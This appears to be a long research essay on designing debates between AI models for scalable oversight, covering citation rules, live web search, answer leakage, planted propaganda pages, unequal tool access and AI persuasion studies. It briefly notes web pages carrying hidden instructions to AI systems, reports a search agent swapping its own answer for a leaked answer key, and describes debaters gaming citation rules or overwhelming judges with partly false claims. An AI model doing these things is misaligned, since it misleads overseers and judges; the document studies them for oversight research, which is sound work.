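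Penalties from student debate need more changes before they suit debate between models. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Evidence Violation Protest Form*, a team loses the round if its formal challenge fails. This discourages students from making careless accusations. In a debate between models, a program can check every citation without an accusation, so the penalty would mainly discourage an honest debater from pointing out a doubtful source.

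Students who break the most serious rules can go unranked in that session, and the association may inform their school. A model has no school record, so it has to be penalized in the debate or in training. In an experiment on judge accuracy, striking out the bad claim is better than making the debater lose automatically. With an automatic loss, a debater defending the correct answer could lose because of one miscopied sentence, and the verdict would no longer reflect what the judge believed.

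### A citation rule for AI debaters

A workable rule for debates between models has three parts:

1. Every sentence that states a fact carries a source, a *locator* (the page, section or paragraph) and the exact passage.
2. The debater labels each inference as an inference and names the facts behind it.
3. A claim without a source counts as argument only. The judge may consider whether it is reasonable but may not treat it as an established fact.

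The table applies the rule to some invented sentences from Debater A's speech about deer and speed limits.

| Sentence | Type | What the debater must supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Collisions in the fourteen counties fell from 412 to 284." | Fact | The study, the page, and the passage with both numbers |
| "That is a fall of 31%." | Inference | The two numbers and the calculation |
| "The lower limit probably caused the fall." | Inference | The facts behind it, such as figures from counties that kept the old limit |
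| "A slower driver has more time to brake." | Argument | Nothing |
| "I found no study that shows the opposite." | Fact about a search | A record of the search, made by a program |

The debaters are most likely to disagree about the third row. The label lets the judge see that the step about what caused the fall is the debater's own, when the judge might otherwise assume that the study had shown it. B can then attack that step by showing that winter weather had changed.

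The last row has no passage to quote because no document can prove that the debater found nothing. A record of the search terms and the date at least lets the opponent see how thorough the search was. The same applies when a debater says it has run a calculation or tested a link.

Before the judge reads a speech, a program should confirm that each source exists and that the cited passage appears at the locator. The COVID-19 debates by Rahman and colleagues required only a debater's own tag and a web address. An entailment model can then flag passages that don't seem to support their sentences. These models make a fair number of mistakes, so the opponent and judge should use the flags only to see where to look, and the judge should decide.

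Debaters will look for ways around the citation rule. One way is to present a fact as an inference, for example "it is reasonable to conclude" that collisions fell by a third. If the debater can't name the facts behind the conclusion, the judge should treat it as argument. Another way is to add citations just to look better supported. Parrish and colleagues found that judges favoured answers with more snippets, so a limit of three passages per sentence, as in ALCE, is sensible.

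The rule also shouldn't penalize honest debaters for citing their sources. If citations count toward the word limit, a debater who documents every fact has less room to argue than one who documents none. The designer can exclude citations from the word count and limit the length of quoted passages separately. Debaters also don't need to cite a fact that both sides accept. If B agrees that collisions fell and disputes only the cause, A can use the space to argue about the cause.

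To check whether the rule is working, someone should read a random sample of perhaps fifty citations each from the correct and incorrect sides and count how many support their sentences. The designer should report the two figures separately. If the incorrect side's citations support its sentences much less often and judges still choose that side, the judges are probably not reading the passages. If both sides' citations support their sentences equally often, the documents may contain real evidence for both answers, or the incorrect side may be choosing true but misleading passages. Someone would have to read the full sources to find out which.

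## What live search brings into a debate

Live search lets debaters argue about events that no document set or training data covers yet. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had done it, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Neither a document set frozen in May nor the training data of a model finished that month would cover the attack, so two debaters arguing over who was responsible would have to search for evidence.

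Older questions can need newer documents too. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. It reversed this policy in May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses this case to show that a claim can stay the same while what people can know about it changes. Debaters limited to documents from April 2020 would have given a judge in 2021 outdated evidence. Live search can also fill gaps that the compiler of a closed set didn't notice.

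Models can answer many more questions when they can search. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent from Alibaba, on medical exam questions. Web search raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3% on one set and from 28.5% to 40.6% on a harder set. Part of this gain came from pages that contained the exam answers. Live search can bring this problem and several others into a debate.

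### From a query to a sentence in the debate

Suppose Debater A has to argue that lower night-time speed limits reduce collisions with deer. A might search for "studies showing lower speed limits reduce deer collisions". This wording favours pages that report a reduction. A careful study that found no change may contain fewer of these words and so appear further down the results.

The search engine ranks the matching pages and returns a short list, with a few lines from each. Its operator can change the ranking at any time, and website owners try to influence it. A will probably look only at the first page or two of results.

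When A then opens a page, the software may pass on only part of the text. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected tens of thousands of web pages and used a program to select the most relevant passages from any page longer than 7,680 tokens. They warn that this can miss information scattered through the rest of the page. The extract A receives might include a 31% fall in collisions but omit a later paragraph about that year's mild winter. A page can also contain hidden instructions to AI systems, which a model may follow instead of the experimenter's.

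Finally, A writes a sentence for the judge: "A study of fourteen counties found that lower limits cut collisions by 31%." This may overstate the source, as models often do when they cite, even with no side to defend. The judge sees the sentence and perhaps a quoted passage, but not the query, the results that A ignored, or the rest of the page. B can dispute the sentence but has to guess how A found the study.

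### What debaters gain from retrieval

Several debate systems use *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents during the debate and adds them to the debaters' prompts. The documents can come from the live web or a saved collection.

In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) let their debating models search the open web. Each model picks keywords from the topic and any arguments its opponent has made, searches for them, and uses the results in its next speech. The researchers scored debates on 100 topics by averaging six ratings between 0 and 1, four for presentation and two for logic and factual accuracy. Web search raised the score of a small Llama model from 0.393 to 0.445, and the score of a version the researchers had trained to debate from 0.678 to 0.732.

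In the untrained model, most of the improvement was in logic and factual accuracy, where the average rose from 0.448 to 0.573. But the accuracy rating also depends on a web search. A language model splits each speech into separate claims, looks them up online, and counts how many seem true. If a debater repeats a false claim from a popular page, the checker may find the same page and accept the claim. Of the six ratings, factual accuracy also had the lowest correlation with human ratings, at 0.23. The experiment did not measure whether a judge picked correct answers.

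*Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, measured the accuracy of ED2D, a system in which two teams of GPT-4o agents debate whether a news claim is real or fake and a panel of model judges decides. The system identifies up to five important names or concepts in the claim and looks them up through a Wikipedia-based service. A model labels each retrieved passage as supporting, refuting or neutral, and the debaters use the passages in their arguments.

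ED2D was more accurate than an earlier version of the same debate that had no retrieval. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.6% on one existing dataset and from 81.7% to 84.5% on another. On 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed in the first half of 2025, it rose from 74.1% to 77.9%. These claims were newer than GPT-4o's training data, so the larger gain fits the idea that retrieval helps most when the facts aren't in that data. Evidence also helped without a debate, raising a single GPT-4o model's accuracy on the same claims from 60.0% to 69.4%.

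The researchers also tested how ED2D's debates affected 200 people, who each judged ten true and ten false claims. Some saw only the claims. Others also saw ED2D's verdict and debate transcript, the Snopes article, or both. Half the participants saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half saw claims it had misjudged. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

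| What people saw | False claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's debate | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes article | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

A debate with retrieved evidence can be wrong and still very persuasive. When ED2D was wrong, people who read its debate did about 17 percentage points worse than people who had no help. People who read both the debate and the correct Snopes article did better than those with no help, but 7 to 13 points worse than those who read only the Snopes article. This happened even though participants knew that some explanations might be unreliable and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They saw the verdict, the arguments and the evidence together, so the study can't show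 which of these misled them.

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, March 2026) introduced PROClaim, a system that checks claims about COVID-19 against a fixed collection of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. In each round, both debaters name something missing from the evidence and propose a query. A model acting as the court refines the query, and the system adds passages that differ enough from those it already has. Three model judges then vote.

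PROClaim was right 81.7% of the time on 120 claims. Without its repeated retrieval, accuracy fell to 74.2% and the average number of evidence items fell from 67.5 to 37.5. The judges agreed more often when they had less evidence, which Chowdhury and colleagues interpret as confident agreement on wrong answers. Agreement between judges therefore isn't a reliable sign that the debaters found enough evidence.

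GPT-5-mini answering alone after a single retrieval step was 85.8% accurate, which was better than PROClaim's full courtroom. The researchers argue that PROClaim is still useful because people can trace how it reached a verdict. But its results give little reason to think that debate is the best way to use retrieved documents.

None of these experiments separates the effect of live search from the effect of retrieval in general. The *InspireDebate* experiment compares web search with no search, and the ED2D experiment compares Wikipedia with no evidence. PROClaim uses only its fixed collection, and its developers leave live queries to future work. A researcher could separate the two effects by running the same debates once with live search and once with a saved set of relevant pages. For now, the gains support giving debaters relevant documents, which a closed set can also provide.

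### Queries that look for one answer

A debater with an assigned answer has a reason to search only for pages that support it. This may do little harm if the opponent searches equally well for the other side. PROClaim relies on such one-sided searches. Before the debate, a model writes one query to find supporting evidence and another to find contrary evidence, and each side can then challenge what the other found. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a single neutral search tends to return the most common kind of paper and miss important exceptions. They used the two opposing queries in every version they tested, so they could not measure the effect of using them.

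In one experiment, the two sides swapped positions and debated again. Without this second debate, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5%, and the evidence pool shrank from 67.5 items to 54.0. The models had therefore missed useful documents in the first debate, possibly because each was looking for evidence for only one answer. But the second debate also nearly doubled the number of rounds, so the extra searching might have found more documents even without the swap.

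One-sided searching is more dangerous when the web itself is one-sided. If a rumour has spread widely and nobody has yet published a correction, the debater defending the rumour will find plenty to cite and the opponent will find almost nothing. University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack told NPR about a working paper in which he found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

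The language of a query can also matter. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. The researchers think the government's control of the media has influenced the models. The study doesn't isolate the effect of search, but a debater could choose to search in whichever language has more pages supporting its side.

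### Results that change between runs

A debate can end differently when repeated with the same documents. PROClaim's accuracy was 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0% in three runs. Its document collection was fixed, so a changing search engine can't explain the difference. Chowdhury and colleagues mainly attribute it to chance variation in the models' outputs, which can build up as agents respond to one another. In the third run, the way a model divided the claims into smaller statements biased the retrieval, and the judges became worse at recognising false claims. The judges agreed with each other about as much as in the other runs, so their votes would not have revealed the problem.

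No score on 120 claims rounds to 79.0%, so the third run may have covered a different number of claims. Even so, the spread is much larger than the one to four points that ED2D gained from adding retrieval. A single run of each version can't reliably detect a gain that small if the results vary this much.

With live search, the documents can change between runs too. *Noise from live search* is variation and error caused by what the search happened to return, not by the question or the debaters' skill. If an experimenter runs a deer debate on Monday and again on Friday and gets a different verdict, the cause could be a new page, a change in the search ranking, or chance variation in the models. This noise is a particular problem when an experimenter runs all the consultancies one month and all the debates the next, because one procedure may have had better search results.

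El Lahib and colleagues measured how often supposedly older pages contain later information. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and asked Google for pages from before each question opened. About a third of the pages (33.2%) contained later information. One was a database of missile launches from 2017 that had since added launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article with nothing new in its main text, but its box of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

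The share was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 and 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages had had more time to change. Dates on the pages didn't reliably reveal the changes. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. In a debate, a page may therefore support Debater A's sentence when A reads it but not when the opponent opens it, or the reverse.

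Search output can also disappear. After NPR told Microsoft about questions that Bing's search summaries had answered badly, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. This was probably good for users, but nobody can now repeat that part of the test. A web page's owner can also remove it after a debater cites it, and then even an honest debater can't prove what it contained unless someone saved a copy.

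### Planted pages and the NPR test

Some publishers create pages to spread falsehoods, and researchers worry that governments will use such pages to influence AI systems' answers. Pro-Kremlin outlets have long published large numbers of articles, and at least one now uses AI to write more. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found Microsoft's Copilot citing AmigoNews.net for a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. The site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. An exact quotation from the cited article would still pass a program's check that quotations match their sources.

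Chatbots have become more exposed to such pages as they have gained web access. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which they spread false claims had doubled in a year, according to a NewsGuard audit. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives the audit's figures for controversial news topics, on which chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

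If all the other answers rejected the false claim, correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. Web access and a greater willingness to answer may therefore have produced more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones. Debaters are in a similar position to the newer chatbots, because a debater can't decline to argue.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a more detailed test. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote one neutral question, such as whether something had happened, and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with internet access.

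NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it corrected the false story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time. All of them rejected the suggestion that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a failure when a chatbot did not challenge the false story in any way, or when the only relevant links on a search engine's first page repeated it. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, although they still debunked most of the stories.

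Some unsuccessful answers mixed good and bad information. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and it attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the story came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A debater trying to win would have reason to leave that warning out.

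The test is fairly small, all the questions were in English, and NPR checked only the main factual claims in each answer. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

The results suggest that a model with web access can often find good reasons to reject a planted story, which is encouraging for an honest debater. But a chatbot is free to say that a question rests on a falsehood, while a debater assigned to argue that Ukraine bombed the monastery has to look for pages that support this, and the Kremlin-aligned outlets have already published them. The test doesn't measure how often debaters would cite such pages or how often a judge would believe them.

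Some of the chatbots' success may also depend on fact-checks that had already been published. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers have found that models can do much better on such questions when their training data includes fact-checking articles. A chatbot that finds such an article while searching has a similar advantage.

### When a debater finds the answer

Experimenters score judges on questions with known answers, and those answers are often online. *Answer leakage* happens when a debater finds the answer key or a published verdict instead of evidence on the question. Leakage can make a debate look successful even if the arguments contributed nothing.

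*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examines leakage in three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer but replaced it with the one in the dataset. Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%.

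Blocking one site doesn't stop answers from leaking, because they also appear on study sites and forums. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that their search agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical dataset. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical dataset. The researchers estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, so it probably explains only part of the improvement from web search. However, their detector missed about one in six of the leaks that human labelers identified in one dataset.

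A web search can find the correct answer without leakage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a search for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions, but only 13.8% met a stricter test that also required much of the question's wording. Some of the pages that had the answer but not the wording may have been ordinary reference sources, which a search should find.

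A published fact-check is harder to classify because it contains both evidence and a verdict. Suppose two debaters argue over a rumour that Snopes has rated false. The debater assigned to call it false searches for the rumour, finds the Snopes article and can quote a professional who has already weighed the evidence. The opponent has nothing of similar authority. The judge sides with Snopes, and the experimenter marks the judge correct because the answer key came from the same article.

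This result shows that the search engine found the article and the judge trusted it, but not that the debaters argued well or that the judge could assess their arguments. In the ED2D study, people who read only the claim and the Snopes article, without any debate, were right between 81% and 89% of the time. A debate in which one side quotes that article could do just as well even if the rest of the transcript were useless. The experimenter would then overestimate how much debate would help with a rumour that nobody has checked.

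Some researchers remove fact-checks from their datasets for this reason. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduces QuanTemp++, a collection of numerical claims. Its developers excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites and asked search engines only for pages published before each claim. They point out that a real fact-checker would have had only this earlier evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checking system with a similar date limit, meant to exclude later news and the fact-check that supplied the correct answer.

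Search engines don't reliably enforce date limits. El Lahib and colleagues searched for forecasting questions with results limited to older pages, but still found at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

They then had a language model forecast the outcomes of 93 questions from 2025 and measured its Brier score (lower is better). The model scored 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with documents that contained no later information, little better than answering "50%" every time. With documents that revealed or strongly hinted at the answer, it scored 0.108. An experimenter who trusted the date filter could easily have concluded that searching made the model good at forecasting.

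The effect seems smaller in fact-checking once researchers remove fact-checking sites. Lu and Setiawan worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims, and gave a language model either only the evidence published before each claim or all of it. Accuracy was 78.2% with the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. They attribute 3.1 points of this difference to hindsight. The rest is probably due to how little evidence had a known date, since more than half of the claims in this analysis had no usable earlier evidence.

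On QuanTemp++, evidence dated after the claim made almost no difference, and it was only 4.1% of all the evidence. This figure may be too low because Lu and Setiawan relied mainly on dates in web addresses and search results, and an updated page can keep its old date.

Turning off live search doesn't remove leakage entirely, because a model may remember from its training how events turned out. Lu and Setiawan asked a model to judge claims without any documents, then hid the names of people, places and organisations and asked again. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. It rated the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19 as certainly true, but rejected the same sentence when the names were hidden. The model had apparently relied on its memory of the event, though some claims are also harder to judge without names.

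Whether debaters should be allowed to use a published verdict depends on the purpose of the debate. Someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true should want a debater to find a Snopes article about it, and the opponent can still point out any mistakes in the article. An experimenter testing whether debate helps judges needs questions that nobody has publicly settled. Questions about recent events are the easiest of these to find, but the experimenter may have to wait months for a reliable answer before scoring the judge.

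## When one side can search and the other cannot

Suppose Debater A can search the web during the deer debate, while Debater B has to argue from memory. A cites six studies, B cites none, and the judge picks A's answer. A may well be right, but it may also have won only because B couldn't look for studies that contradict A's answer.

Access to search can also differ between the debaters and the judge, or between an AI and a human opponent. The table shows what a win measures in each case and why a designer might want unequal access.

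| Who can search | What a win measures | When a designer might want this |
|---|---|---|
| One debater but not the other | The value of search as well as the strength of the answer | To find out what search adds, or whether an honest debater can beat a better-equipped opponent |
| Both debaters but not the judge | Success in persuading someone who can't look things up | To imitate people overseeing an AI that knows more than they do |
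| An AI but not its human opponent | The AI's debating skill combined with its search tool and speed | To compare a whole AI system with a person, not to find out which answer is right |

### Only one debater can search

A designer can separate the value of search from the strength of the answer by running each question twice, giving search to the correct side once and to the wrong side once. Suppose judges are right in 90% of debates when only the correct side can search, and in 60% when only the wrong side can. The 30-point gap shows how much the verdict depends on which side can search. An experimenter who ran only the first version would report 90% and might attribute that accuracy to debate.

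Swapping sides also helps when one debater is better at debating. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), pairs of models debated with the sides balanced between them. OpenAI's o3 won 69% of its debates against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the sides were balanced, these figures reflect o3's skill as a debater rather than which answers it defended.

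Two copies of one model with the same search tool are more evenly matched. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* finds that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe, so one copy may still have an advantage on a particular question. That advantage helps the honest side when the model's belief is correct and hurts it when the belief is wrong.

Giving search only to the dishonest debater can be a useful stress test. If judges still usually pick the correct answer, the designer has some reason to trust them when access is equal. If they don't, the designer has to find out whether the honest debater lacked evidence or the judge ignored good arguments.

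### Only the debaters have the tool

In most debate experiments, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Kenton and colleagues object that this tests missing information more than missing ability. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a calculator instead. GPT-4o-mini judged debates on 100 grade-school word problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku debated with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 debated only without it.

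The researchers argue that judge accuracy is a poor way to compare oversight procedures. A judge who always believed the answer an AI chose would provide no oversight but could still be very accurate. In a small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it. Let *f* be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The *agent score difference* is

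log *t* − log *f*

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability *t* = 0.8 and a lying one with probability *f* = 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The probabilities can add to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A judge who always believes the AI has *t* = *f* = 1 and scores 0, since lying works as well as telling the truth.

In a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript in both runs, so *f* = 1 − *t*. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 must then give the false one 0.2, and the score rises to about 1.39. Here the new score measures much the same thing as judge accuracy. The two measures differ for consultancy, where the judge may believe the consultant whichever answer it argues for.

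A single probability of zero would make the logarithmic score infinite, so the published results use a version derived from the Brier score. This version simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*) and ranges from −2 to 2.

| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One AI argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

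Debate did best, but it was only slightly better than the judge alone. The scores mean that the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 81% alone and about 85% after a debate. More turns made no significant difference.

The judge did very badly in consultancy, where, by the same formula, it believed truthful consultants only 14 to 18 percentage points more than lying ones. It did much better after reading a single argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. They tested only one small judge model, so a stronger model or a person might question a consultant more effectively.

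The researchers did not report separate results for debaters with the calculator, so the experiment can't show how much the tool mattered. It probably mattered little, because a calculator doesn't help debaters spot conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong number. The instructions for writing the wrong answers asked for mistakes of this kind, since debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic errors.

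With a calculator, as with a search engine, the judge has only the debater's account of the output unless the software shows it directly. But a calculator gives everyone the same result for the same sum, and a judge can check a simple sum by hand. Search results are less stable and less reliable, and a debater can run ten searches and mention only the most helpful result. The calculator experiment therefore provides little evidence about search. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list web search among the tools that future experiments could test.

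### An AI against human experts

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants discussed a British policy question, such as whether to keep the monarchy. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

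These conversations were closer to consultancies than to debates, because nobody argued the other side. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so the results measure persuasion rather than the accuracy of judges.

The human experts included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The experts chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger.

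43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, studied their old transcripts, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages became longer and contained more factual claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost this lead when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the speed and length limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

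Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's normal advantage to the amount of information it can provide. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. People who talked to the slower version rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

This evidence is strong but doesn't isolate the number of claims as the cause, because the researchers limited speed and length together. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to just under five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them, so something besides the number of claims must have helped the humans.

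The experiment also can't show what search contributes. The methods section mentions no search tool for the AI and doesn't state whether the human persuaders could look things up during a conversation. If they could, they had little time for it, because a conversation ended when either person was inactive for four minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters had to retype anything they wanted from their notes. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed the debaters down.

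The researchers used a program to extract the factual claims from every persuader's messages and check them with web searches. On average, some AI models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. But these checks were part of the analysis, so no one could use them to catch a false claim during a conversation.

By a follow-up survey in September 2026, the effects of both AI and human persuasion had faded substantially. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. These doubts matter less for a judged debate, where the judge also reads text closely for a short time and decides straight afterwards.

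People did better against an AI when they could answer its arguments. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each between Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and 20 experienced human debaters. One side argued for a motion and the other against it. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

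Llama 3.1 is much older than most of the models in the persuasion experiment, and the format was different, so we can't conclude that having an opponent removes the AI's advantage. Equal scores for evidence also don't show that the model and the humans had equal access to sources, because a rater can't tell from a speech how the speaker found a fact.

Some AI debating systems have had much better access to sources than their human opponents. IBM's Project Debater could scan more than 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages, according to Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. Despite this difference in access, the system and a former Israeli champion had equal speaking time in a public debate described in IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, with four minutes each to open, four to reply and two to summarise.

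The scoring can add another inequality. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) tested Agent4Debate, a system in which several AI agents prepare a speech together. One of them is a "Searcher", according to Hugging Face's *Debate Championship for LLMs*. The system's ten human opponents spoke aloud, and software transcribed their speeches. They scored lower for their use of sources, partly because people rarely read out references when they speak, so the score doesn't show that they had weaker evidence.

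### Checking takes longer than citing

A debater can overwhelm a judge with sources even if all of them are genuine. Reading enough of a source to see whether it supports the claim takes much longer than citing it.

Suppose an AI debater needs 20 seconds to find and cite a study, and a human judge needs four minutes to check one. The debater can prepare a speech citing 12 studies in four minutes, but the judge needs 48 minutes to check them. If both debaters do this in each of three rounds, the judge needs almost five hours to check all 72 studies.

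A judge with only half an hour can check seven of the 72 studies. If three of the 72 don't support the claims they accompany, a judge who picks seven at random has a 73% chance of missing all three. The judge may then trust the whole list more because the seven were fine. Reading faster reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For a model judge, 72 pages of 5,000 tokens each come to 360,000 tokens, and the designer pays for all of them.

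Checking a study takes longer than citing it, which favours careless debaters. If a person spends four minutes checking each study and 20 seconds citing it, an opponent who cites at the same pace without checking can cite 13 studies for every one of theirs.

Replying to a citation can also take more words than making one. A might need 15 words to cite a study on deer, and B might need 45 to explain that the study covered only a mild winter. If each has 150 words, A can cite ten studies and B can answer three. A judge could take B's silence on the other seven for agreement. If the studies share a weakness, B would do better to point that out, for example that none of the ten compared its counties with others that kept the old speed limit.

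In debating, this tactic is called a *Gish gallop*, after the American creationist Duane Gish. It doesn't require dishonesty, but models pushed to supply more facts may also get more of them wrong. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which AI persuaded people with large amounts of information, not all of it true. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column, reports that models in the experiment produced about 25 claims in ten minutes when instructed to focus on facts, and that the accuracy of one GPT-4 model fell from 78% to 62%.

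### Making the debate more equal

The designer can put every page that either debater opens into a shared pool that both may cite. This makes a one-sided search less of a problem, because a page that A opened for its 31% figure may also contain the paragraph about the mild winter that B needs.

If debaters share the pages they open, each has less reason to search hard, because its opponent can use whatever it finds. A debater could also bury a damaging page by opening dozens of irrelevant ones. The better reader will still get more out of the shared pool, and this advantage matters most when the pool is very large, like the three million cards available to DeepDebater. The pool also won't contain evidence that neither debater looked for.

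**Equal query budgets** give each debater the same number of searches and page views, and they are easy to enforce. They may also improve the citations, since Onweller and colleagues found that models' sources supported fewer of their claims when the models could make many more tool calls. But the honest debater may run out of searches before finding a study with an unusual title.

Equal query budgets also don't correct for a web that mostly supports one side, because ten queries may be enough for one debater and too few for the other. If one debater is human, equal budgets favour the AI, which can read 20 pages in the time a person takes to read one. The designer could give the person more time or limit the AI to the number of pages a person can read.

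A word limit reduces how much the judge has to check, but it leaves less room for context and careful qualifications, and it doesn't restrict how many claims a debater fits into the space. A separate limit on new sources would help more. If each speech could introduce three instead of 12, the judge in the example would face 18 studies, and checking seven would cover 39% of them instead of about 10%.

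Models don't reliably obey length instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some wrote too much and others too little, so they adjusted the target every day to bring the AI's average into line with the humans'. The target for the rest of the messages was

(human average − share collected × AI average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

For example, if the human average is 50 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of the messages, the new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 40 words. This works well for comparing averages across a thousand conversations, but it doesn't make any single conversation fair. In a debate, a program should therefore return an overlong speech to the debater to shorten.

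**Time to inspect the other side's sources.** The designer can pause the debate after each speech so that the opponent can open the cited pages, and can reserve some queries for checking them. The opponent has the best reason to look for mistakes, and can point the judge to the two or three citations most worth checking. This makes it risky to pad a speech with extra sources, because each one gives the opponent another chance to find a mistake.

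The pauses make debates slower and more expensive, especially with human debaters. A model can also check much more in five minutes than a person, who could check only one study in the earlier example. If the opponent objects to a source, the judge still has to decide which debater has described it correctly.

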